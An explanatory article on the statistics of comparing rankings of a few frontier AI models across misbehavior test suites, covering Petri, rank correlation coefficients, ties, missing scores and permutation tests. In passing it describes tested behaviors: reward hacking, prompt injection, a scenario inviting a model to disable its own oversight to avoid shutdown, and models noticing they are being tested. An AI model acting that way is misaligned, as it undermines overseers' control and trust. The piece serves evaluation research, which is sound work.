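# Statistical power of rank-agreement comparisons across a handful of frontier AI models

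## Comparing two rankings of the same few models

Rank agreement is the degree to which two or more tests put the same things in the same order. In AI evaluation, those things are usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many of the tests measure misbehavior, such as how often a model deceives its user or cheats on a task. If two tests give similar orders, they may well measure something in common, though the similarity is only some evidence of this. If the orders differ, someone choosing a model might pick a different one depending on which test they used.

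Two rankings of frontier models are hard to compare because there are so few models to rank. Only a handful of companies build them, and testing takes time and money, so a published comparison often covers only five to fifteen. With rankings that short, two can look similar by chance, and even tests that measure the same thing can produce rankings that look unrelated. The comparison therefore has low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting agreement of a given size when it exists.

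Comparing two rankings also requires scores for the same models in both, which news coverage does not always provide. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that covers frontier models on 17 benchmarks. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (collecting the score without doing the intended task), at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. On a benchmark of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg concludes that performance can vary a good deal with the type of test. The article's figures can't establish this, though it may well be true, because no model in the article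 has a score on both benchmarks.

### How a suite produces a ranking

A suite is a fixed set of test situations, called scenarios, with a scoring rule that gives each model one score. The panel is the set of models that every suite in a comparison has scored. These suites are meant to measure propensity, which is how often a model shows a behavior when it has the opportunity, rather than whether it can. A model that could write a convincing lie but never does has the ability to deceive but a propensity of zero.

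Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is a good real example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it as open-source software in October 2025. Each scenario starts from a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language. In one seed, an AI system that supports clinical decisions at a hospital finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favor expensive treatments. The system can also switch off its own oversight. A second AI model, the auditor, reads the seed, invents the necessary files and people, and talks to the model being tested, the target. The auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception of the user or self-preservation.

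A seed specifies less than a fixed exam question does. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents new data and user replies on each run, which makes two runs of the same scenario hard to compare. Some of the difference between two models' scores therefore comes from what the auditor invented.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the company ran 14 target models on 111 seeds for the first release. Five models served as both auditors and judges. Each target went through every seed once per auditor, which made 555 transcripts, and each of the five judges scored every transcript, which made 2,775 scores per target. That is a lot of data for some purposes, but it covers only 111 different situations, and the 25 scores from each seed are far from independent.

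Petri's overall score for "misaligned behavior" runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In its launch announcement, Anthropic ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on this score, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 "by a slight margin". In the accompanying chart, which shows 13 of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 0.15, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini close behind, while four models at the far end score between about 0.42 and 0.44. Seven of the 13 models are therefore in two tight clusters. A ranking still spaces them evenly, so the step from first to second counts as much as the step from a good model to a much worse one. The wide gap between the clusters is probably real, but the order within each might well change on a second run.

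The main reason to compare rankings instead of scores is that the scores have no natural scale. Petri averages each dimension over every seed, including the many that give a model no occasion for the behavior, so an average of 0.15 doesn't mean that the model misbehaves 15% of the time. Adding more seeds about deception may raise every model's deception score, so Anthropic tells readers to treat the values as relative. Two suites with different seeds will produce scores on different scales, which leaves the order of the models as the most obvious thing to compare.

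Anthropic draws 95% error bars around each average but does not explain in the post how it calculated them. Bars that treated all 2,775 scores as independent would be too narrow. The usual kinds of error bars also would not cover a consistent bias. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than the other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to speculate about whether it is being tested, so Anthropic expects some of the model's scores to be slight underestimates. Either effect could plausibly be as large as a slight margin between two models. Anthropic also writes in the post that the two leaders "roughly tie" across most dimensions, which seems the safer reading, and the launch announcement calls the whole evaluation "very provisional".

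### Petri 2.0 and Petri 3.0

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and rewrote many of the old ones to be more realistic. It also added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages and sends back those that look too artificial. It used two auditors and three judges, down from five of each. Each target had 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores, so the new comparison covered more situations than the first but had fewer transcripts per model. The charts again show 95% error bars for the averages but not for the ranks. There is another near-tie at the top, where Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 "perform similarly well".

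Anthropic tested the effect of the realism measures separately, on ten models. Together, the measures reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test, with a median relative drop of 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models. Unprompted initiative, where a model takes a drastic step that nobody requested, fell for several models. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was probably because the rewritten scenarios buried the temptation among ordinary material and some models missed it. An edit that lowers some models' scores but not others' can change the ranking even though the models haven't changed.

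A third version followed in May 2026, when Anthropic passed the software to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic described the changes, which were a cleaner split between auditor and target and an add-on that runs the target inside its real deployment software, but gave no new comparison of models. The later updates in Meridian Labs' version history, up to 3.0.9, are also software changes.

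In the documentation for the new version, Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends the strongest available judge, because a weaker one adds noise that can "swamp real differences between targets", and suggests running each scenario several times for more confidence. *Interpreting Results*, also from Meridian Labs, advises users who change the scoring rubric to re-run every side of a comparison. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic changed the seeds, the auditors, the judges and some of the targets, so the two published rankings are best thought of as the output of two related suites. A comparison would have to start with the models that both suites scored.

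### An example with eight models

Published comparisons have complications like these, so a small invented example with all the data visible is useful. Suppose two suites each test the same eight models, A to H, on 100 scenarios, and a judge flags every transcript in which the model misbehaved. The model with the fewest flags gets rank 1.

| Model | Flags on suite 1 | Rank on suite 1 | Flags on suite 2 | Rank on suite 2 |
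|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| G | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| H | 14 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

From best to worst, suite 1 ranks eight models A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, and suite 2 ranks them B, C, A, E, G, D, H, F. No model has the same rank on both suites, which suggests disagreement. However, no model moves by more than two places, and A, B and C are the top three on both suites, which suggests agreement. A coefficient of rank agreement reduces this pattern to one number, which gives people a common measure to discuss.

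The flag counts behind the ranks are close together. On suite 1, five of the seven gaps between adjacent models are only one or two transcripts, and on suite 2 all seven are. If the judge had flagged three more of B's transcripts on suite 2, B would have fallen from first place to a tie with E for third. Model D has five flags on each suite but ranks fourth on one and sixth on the other, because its rank depends on how the other models did. Suite 1 raised 50 flags in total and suite 2 raised 31, but the ranks don't show this difference in severity.

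### Null hypothesis, p-value, power and interval

The null hypothesis here is that the two rankings are unrelated, so a model's place on suite 1 doesn't help predict its place on suite 2. The p-value is the probability of agreement at least as close as the observed agreement if the null hypothesis is true. Three models can be ranked in six possible orders. If suite 2 were equally likely to produce any of them, it would match suite 1 exactly one time in six, so perfect agreement on three models has a p-value of about 0.17. Researchers commonly require a p-value of 0.05 or less to reject a null hypothesis.

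A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true, though people often misread it as the probability that the hypothesis is true. A large p-value does not prove that two suites disagree, and whether it is even weak evidence of disagreement depends on the test's power. With three models and a threshold of 0.05, the power is zero because even perfect agreement could not reach significance. A finding of "no significant agreement" in such a study was therefore certain before the first scenario ran. With larger panels, the power is above zero and depends on how strong the agreement really is, so a claim about power means little unless it states the size of agreement it assumes.

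An interval gives a range of plausible values instead of a yes or no. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. Model D had five flags in 100 scenarios, which gives an interval of roughly 2% to 11% for its underlying rate. That range includes the observed suite 1 rates of C, E, F and G, which suggests that rare counts don't determine a model's rank precisely. One can also compute an interval for the agreement between two suites, but only after deciding what would count as repeating the study.

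### These models, or models in general

That decision depends on whether someone wants to know if the suites agree on these particular models or if they would agree on other models, including ones nobody has built yet.

A company that must choose among models A to H may want to know whether it matters which suite it consults. Its panel is fixed at these eight models, so the only uncertainty is in their scores. Another 100 scenarios of the same kind would have produced somewhat different counts. More scenarios reduce this uncertainty, and with 100,000 per model, the company would know the eight underlying rates almost exactly on both suites and could see how far the two orders agree. In this case, repeating the study means using new scenarios with the same models.

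Suppose a regulator wants to run only suite 1 on next year's models, expecting suite 2 to rank them the same way. For this purpose, models A to H are a small sample from a wider population. Even if the regulator knew their rates exactly, it would have only eight cases to generalize from, and the close match between their two rankings could be a coincidence that would disappear with a ninth and tenth model. Repeating the comparison here means testing new models, because extra scenarios only make the rates of the existing eight more precise.

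Agreement between two rankings can describe the models tested or support a claim about other models, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried out their own evaluations on each other's models. Anthropic covered six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, and its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI said that its half was not aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons. Agreement between the two companies' results would describe those six models. *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI's post about how it tests for misbehavior, reports that models that scored better on one of its evaluations "tended to do better in production", and OpenAI takes this as a sign that the evaluation is still useful for comparing models. That use extends to models outside the original study, so the number of models behind the word "tended" matters a great deal, but the post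 doesn't give it.

Panels go out of date so quickly that researchers can hardly avoid asking whether two suites would also agree on other models. In a summer 2026 study of misbehavior by AI agents, Anthropic (2026) named 14 models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. None of the 14 was in Petri's first comparison, which was less than a year old. If a study had shown in October 2025 that Petri and a second suite agreed on Petri's first panel, its result would still have held for those models the next summer, but the new study included none of them. Applying the result to the new models would have meant assuming that they resemble the old ones in whatever made the two suites agree, and adding scenarios to the original study could not have tested that assumption.

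## Choosing a coefficient and scoring ties

In the eight-model example, the two most common coefficients of rank agreement are 0.76 and 0.57, both correctly calculated from the same sixteen ranks. A reader who sees only one of them could badly misjudge how it compares with a figure from another study, so it helps to know how each is calculated.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho measures how far models move between the two rankings. For each model, take the difference d between its two ranks and square it. With n models and no ties,

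rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, A, D, F and G move two places and contribute 4 each, while B, C, E and H move one place and contribute 1 each. The squares sum to 20, so rho = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks gives the same value.

Kendall's tau ignores distance and looks at pairs of models. If P is the number of pairs that the two suites order alike and Q the number that they order oppositely, then

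tau = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight models make 28 pairs. The suites rank 22 of them in the same order and six (A–B, A–C, D–E, D–G, F–G and F–H) in opposite orders, so tau = (22 − 6)/28 = 0.57. The chance that the suites agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better behaved is (1 + tau)/2, or 79%.

Rho and tau both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) describes them as rescaled distances, each equal to 1 minus twice the ratio of the distance to its maximum. For rho, the distance is the sum of squared rank differences. For tau, it is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in opposite order. With eight models, the maximum distance is 168 for rho and 28 for tau.

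### Why one threshold cannot serve both

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives a general formula that covers both coefficients and shows why they differ. Tau counts every pair of models equally, while rho multiplies each pair's rank gap on suite 1 by its gap on suite 2 and sums the products. Models A and H are seven places apart on suite 1 and four apart on suite 2, so this pair adds 28 to rho's total. The six pairs that the two suites rank in opposite order all involve models that are close together, and they subtract only 14 in total. Rho therefore gives these disagreements little weight, while tau counts them as six of the 28 pairs.

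Rho usually comes out higher for this reason. Xu and colleagues give formulas for the average value of each coefficient when the underlying scores follow a joint normal distribution. If the scores on two suites had a true correlation of 0.8, panels of eight models would give an average rho of 0.72 and an average tau of 0.59. If "high" agreement meant 0.7 or above, the same two suites would qualify on average rho but not on average tau.

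There is no fixed rate for converting one coefficient into the other. Suppose suite 2 had kept suite 1's order exactly, except that A dropped from first place to seventh. That also puts six pairs in opposite order, so tau is still 0.57. But A's drop alone contributes 36 to the sum of squared differences, which is now 42, and rho falls to 0.50. For long rankings with a tau of 0.57, the bounds that Xu and colleagues quote allow a rho anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.91. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, note that rho is about 1.5 times tau in long, unrelated rankings, where both values are near zero, but this ratio does not extend to strong agreement.

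Tau is probably the better default for a small panel. Swapping two neighbors on one suite always changes tau by the same amount, 0.07 with eight models, so a reader can translate a difference in tau into a number of pairs. The effect of a swap on rho depends on which models change places. Swapping B and C on suite 2 would lower rho by 0.02, and swapping A and E would lower it by 0.10, although the models in each pair differ by a single flag. Rho is the better choice when one large move matters more than several small ones, for example to a regulator who fears that a model near the top on one suite will be near the bottom on another. It is best to choose the coefficient before seeing the results, because an analyst who reports whichever number is larger will mostly report rho.

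### Three or more suites

Kendall's W summarizes agreement among m suites. Add up each model's ranks over all the suites, and let S be the sum of squared differences between these totals and their mean. Without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when all suites give the same order and 0 when every model has the same total. In the example, the totals for A to H are 4, 3, 5, 10, 9, 14, 12 and 15, with a mean of 9, so S is 148 and W is 0.88.

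That looks much better than a rho of 0.76, but it is the same result on a different scale. As Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, explains, W depends only on the mean of rho over all pairs of suites. Turned around, his formula gives

mean rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

A W of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a mean rho of 0.20 with two suites, 0.40 with three and 0.50 with five. Unrelated rankings have an average W of 1/m rather than zero, so W is typically around 0.5 for two unrelated suites. Converting a published W to a mean rho before judging it avoids most of the confusion.

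Legendre warns that W suits only rankings meant to measure the same general property. Two exactly opposite rankings have a W of zero, so a strong negative relation counts as a complete lack of agreement. If one suite reports how often models behave well and the others report how often they misbehave, that suite's ranking has to be reversed before W is calculated.

W can also hide the fact that one suite ranks the models differently from the rest. Legendre, an ecologist, ranked ten sites by the abundance of each of four species of mite and found a W of 0.44, which corresponds to a mean rho of about 0.25, but no pair of species had a rho close to that mean. Three of the species gave fairly similar rankings, with pairwise values of rho from 0.56 to 0.84, while the fourth had values of −0.42, −0.09 and 0.01 with the others. A study that compares four suites should publish all six pairwise values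 as well as W.

### Ties

So far every model has had a different score, but several models often tie on suites that count rare events. Suppose the judge had flagged one transcript each for A, B and C on suite 2. They would tie for the first three places, and each would usually get a rank of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.

Leaderboards often list all three models as first instead. In this example, that would change rho from 0.81 to 0.83, so recomputing ranks from the scores is safer than copying them from a leaderboard. The shortcut formula for rho is also slightly off when there are ties, and the Pearson correlation of the average ranks should replace it.

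For tau, a tied pair is neither alike nor opposite, and there are three common ways to handle it:

- Tau-a keeps the original formula and divides P − Q by all the pairs.
- Tau-b divides P − Q by √((P + Q + T₁)(P + Q + T₂)), where T₁ is the number of pairs tied only on suite 1 and T₂ the number tied only on suite 2.
- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out every tied pair and is (P − Q)/(P + Q).

With A, B and C tied on suite 2, 21 pairs are ordered alike, four are ordered oppositely and three are tied. The numerator, P − Q, is 17 in all three formulas, but the denominator is 28 for tau-a, 26.5 for tau-b and 25 for gamma. The table compares this with the original result and with another tie, where A, E and G share a score.

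| Suite 2 | Alike | Opposite | Tied | tau-a | tau-b | gamma | rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| A, B and C tie | 21 | 4 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| A, E and G tie | 19 | 6 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

When A, B and C tie, every coefficient goes up, although suite 2 now distinguishes fewer models, because the suites disagreed on two of the three lost pairs. When A, E and G tie, every coefficient goes down, because the suites agreed on all three lost pairs. Ties therefore do not bias the result in a predictable direction, and changing one or two flags per model is enough to create them in both cases.

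Gamma has the advantage that it can always reach 1. If suite 2 tied A, B and C but otherwise matched suite 1 exactly, gamma would be 1, but tau-b would be 0.94 and tau-a 0.89. Pohle and colleagues consider tau-b inferior for this reason. Gamma is also easier to interpret. As *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains, it is the share of pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered oppositely, among pairs that both rankings separate, and tau-b has no such simple interpretation.

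Gamma ignores how many pairs remain after ties are dropped. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) calls this behavior "forgetful" and warns that it can produce unnatural results. The choice of coefficient hardly matters with three tied pairs out of 28, but when most pairs are tied, gamma can indicate perfect agreement based on only a few pairs. Tau-b seems the safer main figure for small panels of AI models, where many pairs may be tied. It is also what SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes by default. Reporting the numbers of alike, opposite and tied pairs next to it lets readers calculate the other coefficients.

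W also needs a correction for ties, which subtracts m times the sum of (t³ − t) from the denominator, where t is the number of models in each tied group. When A, B and C are tied, W is 0.90 with the correction and 0.88 without it. Software may not apply the correction by default. The R function *KendallW* leaves it off, though it warns the user when there are ties.

### Suites on which most models score zero

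A suite is saturated when nearly all the models get the best or worst possible score. This is common in tests of serious misbehavior, because developers train their models to avoid it. Suppose suite 2 had flagged only one of the 800 transcripts, so that seven models tied at zero. It would then order only the seven pairs that include the flagged model.

If the flag fell on H, the worst model on suite 1, all seven pairs would be concordant. Gamma would be 1, tau-b 0.50 and tau-a 0.25. If it fell on F, gamma would be 0.43 and tau-b 0.21, and if it fell on A, they would be −1 and −0.50. Gamma can therefore range from perfect agreement to perfect disagreement depending on which model has the one flagged transcript. Tau-b varies half as much, which is still far too much to support a conclusion about the suites.

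If suite 2 had raised no flags, tau-b, gamma and rho would be undefined, because each would require dividing zero by zero. Tau-a would be zero, because its denominator still counts all 28 pairs. A reader might mistake that zero for evidence that the suites are unrelated, when suite 2 would have produced no ranking to compare.

Undefined values cause more trouble when a study averages many coefficients, such as one for each type of misbehavior. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on automatic scoring of machine translations, shows how such an average can mislead. Sorting one metric's scores into a few wide buckets greatly increased its average correlation with the reference scores, but it also left fewer groups of translations with a defined correlation, so the averages before and after covered different data. Similarly, a comparison of AI suites might drop every behavior on which all the models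 scored zero and average the rest. It should report the number of behaviors dropped alongside the average.

*Ties Matter* also criticizes existing versions of tau for giving no credit when both rankings contain the same tie. In its example, one metric gets one of 15 pairs wrong when ties count and another gets six wrong, yet the existing versions of tau score the first metric about the same as the second or lower. One remedy is to report the share of all pairs that both rankings treat the same way, including pairs tied in both. This makes sense when a tie is a judgment that two things are equally good. But when two models both have no flags in 100 scenarios, it may just take more scenarios to tell them apart. Counting that tie as agreement would raise the scores of suites that are too short or too easy.

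### Refusals and missing scores

Models sometimes refuse to take part in a scenario, and the way we score those refusals can change the rank correlation. Suppose D refused 50 of suite 2's 100 scenarios and got its five flags in the other 50. If we count refusals as good behavior, D's rate is 5% and it stays in sixth place. If we exclude them, its rate is 10% and it becomes the worst model on the suite, which lowers rho from 0.76 to 0.62 and tau from 0.57 to 0.43.

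Since these suites are supposed to measure propensity, the best rule for scoring a refusal depends on whether the model had an opportunity to misbehave. In Petri's hospital scenario, a model that declines to start work never finds the memo about the planned shutdown, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would have done. A model that reads the memo and declines to interfere had the opportunity and behaved well. If the transcripts don't show which happened, the analyst can compute and report the coefficient under both rules. The two suites should at least follow the same rule, or part of any disagreement will come from how they treat refusals.

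A model can also be missing its score for the whole suite. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) notes that this is becoming more common as models and benchmarks grow and tests become expensive to run. The simplest solution is to drop the model from both rankings and rank the rest again. That is reasonable, but the coefficient then describes a different panel, which matters when the panel is small. Dropping any one of the eight models changes tau from 0.57 to either 0.52 or 0.62. The change of panel matters more if the missing models have something in common, such as a high price or a developer that restricts testing.

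Filling the gap with last place or an average rank is worse because it invents a result. A more honest approach is to compute tau with the incomplete model in each place it could have taken. If H had no score on suite 2, tau for all eight models would be 0.64 with H in last place and 0.14 with H in first. Assuming no ties, the true value would lie within this range, which shows how much tau depends on the missing score.

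With three or more suites, users may not notice how their software handles missing scores. KendallW switches to a method based on the mean rho over all pairs of suites. The kendall function in another R package drops any model with a missing score from the whole calculation, according to R Documentation's *Kendall's coefficient of concordance W*. The two functions can therefore give different values of W for the same data. By default, SciPy's function for tau passes the missing value through to the result, which is inconvenient but makes the gap obvious. It can also stop with an error or omit the missing value.

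### When only the best or worst model matters

All of these coefficients describe the whole ranking, but many decisions depend on only one end of it. A company that wants one well-behaved model doesn't need the suites to agree on which of F, G and H is worst, and a regulator looking for the most dangerous model may not care about the order of A, B and C.

For such decisions, it is simpler to compare the chosen models directly. The suites in the example disagree about the best model (A or B) and the worst (H or F). They share one of their best two models and all of their best three, so agreement at the top can look absent or perfect depending on how many models are compared. That number should be chosen in advance to fit the decision. Comparing the top three makes sense for a company that will test three finalists in depth, but not for one that will buy a single model. The suites also share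 two of their worst three models, F and H, but two unrelated rankings of eight models would share at least two of their worst three 29% of the time.

The disagreement about first place probably matters little in practice. A company that relied on suite 1 would pick A, which had two flags on suite 2 against none for B, and a difference of two transcripts in 100 may well be noise.

Weighted coefficients are a compromise that keeps the whole ranking but gives the top more influence. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) describes one scheme in which a model's weight is the sum of 1/rank on each suite, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two models' weights. This gives a tau of 0.40 for the example, well below 0.57, mainly because the suites disagree about A and B and about A and C. Numbering the ranks from the worst model instead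 gives 0.37, because the suites also disagree about F and H.

Lombardo points out that these weighted values need not average zero over random rankings, because the weights depend on rank. With three models, this weighted tau averages −0.04 over all six possible orders. Lombardo proposes a transformation that restores an average of zero, but for a panel of eight, it is easier to shuffle one ranking many times and see what values chance produces. The results also depend on the choice of weights, and 1/rank is only a convention. A count of shared models is cruder but much easier to connect to an actual decision.

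## Testing the agreement against chance

The meaning of a rho of 0.76 depends on how often unrelated rankings would score at least as high by chance. A permutation test measures this by holding one ranking fixed, putting the other in every possible order and calculating the coefficient each time. These coefficients form the permutation null distribution, and the p-value is the share of them that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

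### Five models and 120 orders

Suppose suite 1 ranks five models A, B, C, D, E. Suite 2 could rank them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and if the suites are unrelated, each order is equally likely. One of the 120 matches suite 1 exactly. Four more differ from it by one swap of neighbors (A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and E). Each swap reverses one of the ten pairs, which lowers tau to 0.8. Unrelated suites would therefore have a tau of 0.8 or more in 5 cases out of 120, or 4.2%.

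| Pairs in opposite order | Tau | Number of orders | Chance of a tau at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 9 | 11.7% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 15 | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 40.8% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 22 | 59.2% |

The other 49 orders mirror the first five rows, with negative values of tau. Sequence A008302 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the corresponding counts for larger panels, and A161169 gives the running totals.

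A tau of 0.8 passes a one-sided 5% test, with a p-value of 4.2%, but fails a two-sided one. The one-sided test counts only agreement, and most researchers would also want to report a near reversal of suite 1's order in suite 2. A two-sided test counts equally extreme results in both directions, which makes ten orders out of 120, or 8.3%. With five models, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal passes a two-sided test at the 5% level, with a p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%. With four models, no result can pass, because there are only 24 possible orders and even a perfect result has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%.

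A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers chose it before seeing the data and would treat a reversal the same as no relation. It is harder to defend if they chose it because the two-sided test failed.

### Thresholds for larger panels

The thresholds below come from two University of York tables, *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* and *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*. York's columns give one-sided significance levels, so a two-sided 5% test uses the 2.5% column. The second column below gives the standard deviation of rho between unrelated rankings, which is 1/√(n − 1) for n models.

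| Models | Spread of rho by chance | Rho needed | Tau needed | Opposite pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.886 | 0.867 | 1 of 15 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.738 | 0.643 | 5 of 28 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.648 | 0.511 | 11 of 45 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.587 | 0.455 | 18 of 66 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.521 | 0.390 | 32 of 105 |

The threshold for rho is roughly twice its standard deviation under chance, so a quick check needs no table. With eight models, a rho of 0.4 between two suites is only about one standard deviation from zero, and unrelated suites would often produce a value at least that large.

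The test only rejects the idea that the rankings are unrelated, so two suites can pass it without agreeing strongly. With 15 models, they could order 32 of the 105 pairs oppositely and still pass. A company that wants to use one suite in place of the other needs much stronger agreement.

Published tables are not always reliable. *Critical values for Spearman's rank correlation coefficient* differs slightly from other tables in its 5% thresholds for rho with 12 and 15 models (0.591 and 0.525), but this hardly matters. However, its two-sided 1% threshold rises from 0.794 with ten models to 0.818 with 11, when it should fall. York gives 0.755 for 11 models, so 0.818 is probably an error. Chastek and Rahman (2005), in *Revisiting the Kendall Tau Statistic and Kendall's Tau Table Giving P-values*, warn that tables of cut-offs may be inexact for small samples and provide code to calculate the p-value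 itself. An exact p-value is also more informative than a pass or fail.

### The eight-model example at the 5% line

Eight models can be ordered in 40,320 ways. In the example, the two suites order six of the 28 pairs oppositely. According to OEIS, the numbers of orders with zero to six opposite pairs are 1, 7, 27, 76, 174, 343 and 602, which add up to 1,230, or 3.05% of all orders. Doubling that share gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 for tau, which is not significant at the 5% level. Rho is significant, because its value of 0.76 is above the 5% threshold of 0.738, with a p-value of about 0.04.

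Both p-values are correct. They differ partly because rho gives little weight to swaps between closely ranked models, and partly because tau has fewer possible values. With eight models, the next possible tau above 0.57 is 0.64, which has a p-value of 0.03. A nominal 5% test therefore has a false positive rate of only 3.1% with tau, compared with about 4.6% with rho.

Changing a few flags would reverse either result. If the judge had flagged A once and C twice on suite 2, instead of A twice and C once, the suites would agree on one more pair and tau would pass. If the judge had instead flagged A three times and E twice, rho would fall to 0.67 and fail. With the original flags, tau would also pass if the test were one-sided (p = 0.03).

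P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are almost equally strong evidence, and the 5% threshold between them is a convention, so it would be a mistake to read the first as agreement and the second as disagreement. Researchers studying this panel could reasonably report that the two orders are more alike than chance would usually produce, and give the p-value of the coefficient they chose in advance.

### How ties change the null

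Exact tables and many exact calculations assume that no models tie. *Kendall's Tau Distribution*, from the documentation for the statistics program StatsDirect, states this assumption for the program's tau probabilities. When models do tie, shuffling the actual scores, ties included, and recalculating the coefficient after each shuffle solves the problem.

Suppose again that A, B and C tie on suite 2. Swapping tied models changes nothing, so there are 6,720 distinct orders instead of 40,320. The two suites rank four pairs of models in opposite order, and 125 of the 6,720 orders have four or fewer such pairs, so the two-sided p-value is 0.04. Tau-b is 0.6425, just below the table's threshold of 0.6429 for eight untied models. Using the table would therefore make the result appear not significant, although it is significant under the correct test. If A, E and G tie instead, the p-value is 0.13.

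Ties matter most on suites where nearly every model scores zero. If suite 2 had flagged only one of the eight models, that flag would fall on suite 1's worst model by chance one time in eight, so even the best possible result couldn't pass a one-sided test. With one flag each on two models, there are 28 possible outcomes, and the most extreme has a two-sided p-value of 2/28, or 7%. Running more models wouldn't help much if they also scored zero.

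A computer can go through all the possible orders of eight models in moments. Fifteen models have about 1.3 trillion orders, so analysts usually take a random sample of shuffles. With 10,000 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002. Analysts usually add one to both the number of extreme shuffles and the total, because the real order is itself one of the possible orders. This also prevents a p-value of zero.

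Shuffling assumes that the models are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is doubtful when several come from the same developer.

### Searching through many pairs

These calculations apply to a single comparison planned in advance. Six suites make 15 pairs, and a study may well test them all. If the suites were all unrelated and each test had a 5% false positive rate, the study would produce 0.75 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The tests are not quite independent, because each suite appears in five pairs, but 54% is a reasonable guide.

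Highlighting the one significant pair would make it look like a discovery, but roughly half of all such studies would produce one by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 0.05 to 0.0033. With eight models, two suites would then need a tau of at least 0.86, which means they could order at most two of the 28 pairs of models differently. With five models, even identical rankings would fail, because their p-value is 0.017.

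Another method is to shuffle all six rankings independently many times and record the highest of the 15 coefficients each time. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose highest coefficient is at least as high as the one observed. This method accounts for the overlap between pairs and is usually less strict than Bonferroni, but a small panel still provides too little information.

An analyst might compare a single pair of suites using two correlation measures (rho and tau), two rules for scoring refusals, and the panel with and without one awkward model. That makes eight tests, and the published paper may not show that more than one was run. Their results will be similar, so the risk of a false positive is lower than for eight independent tests, but it is still above 5%. The only good protection is to write down the analysis plan before looking at the scores.

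### One test for several suites

Testing W avoids the 15 separate tests by asking whether the suites agree at all as a group. The permutation null works as before, except that the analyst shuffles every suite's ranking independently and recalculates W each time. Only high values count as agreement, so the test is one-sided. The approximate thresholds for eight models are:

| Suites | Average W by chance | W needed at 5% | Equivalent mean rho |
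|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The threshold falls as suites are added because W measures how far apart the models' total ranks are. If the suites are unrelated, a model's high ranks on some tend to be offset by low ranks on others, and this happens more completely with more suites. Ten unrelated suites would give all eight models fairly similar totals, so even a modest gap between the totals would be surprising.

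A W of 0.4 is therefore below the average for two unrelated suites but significant for five. The table also shows that W can be significant even when agreement is weak. Ten suites with a mean rho of 0.11 would have a significant W, although nobody could sensibly use one of them in place of another.

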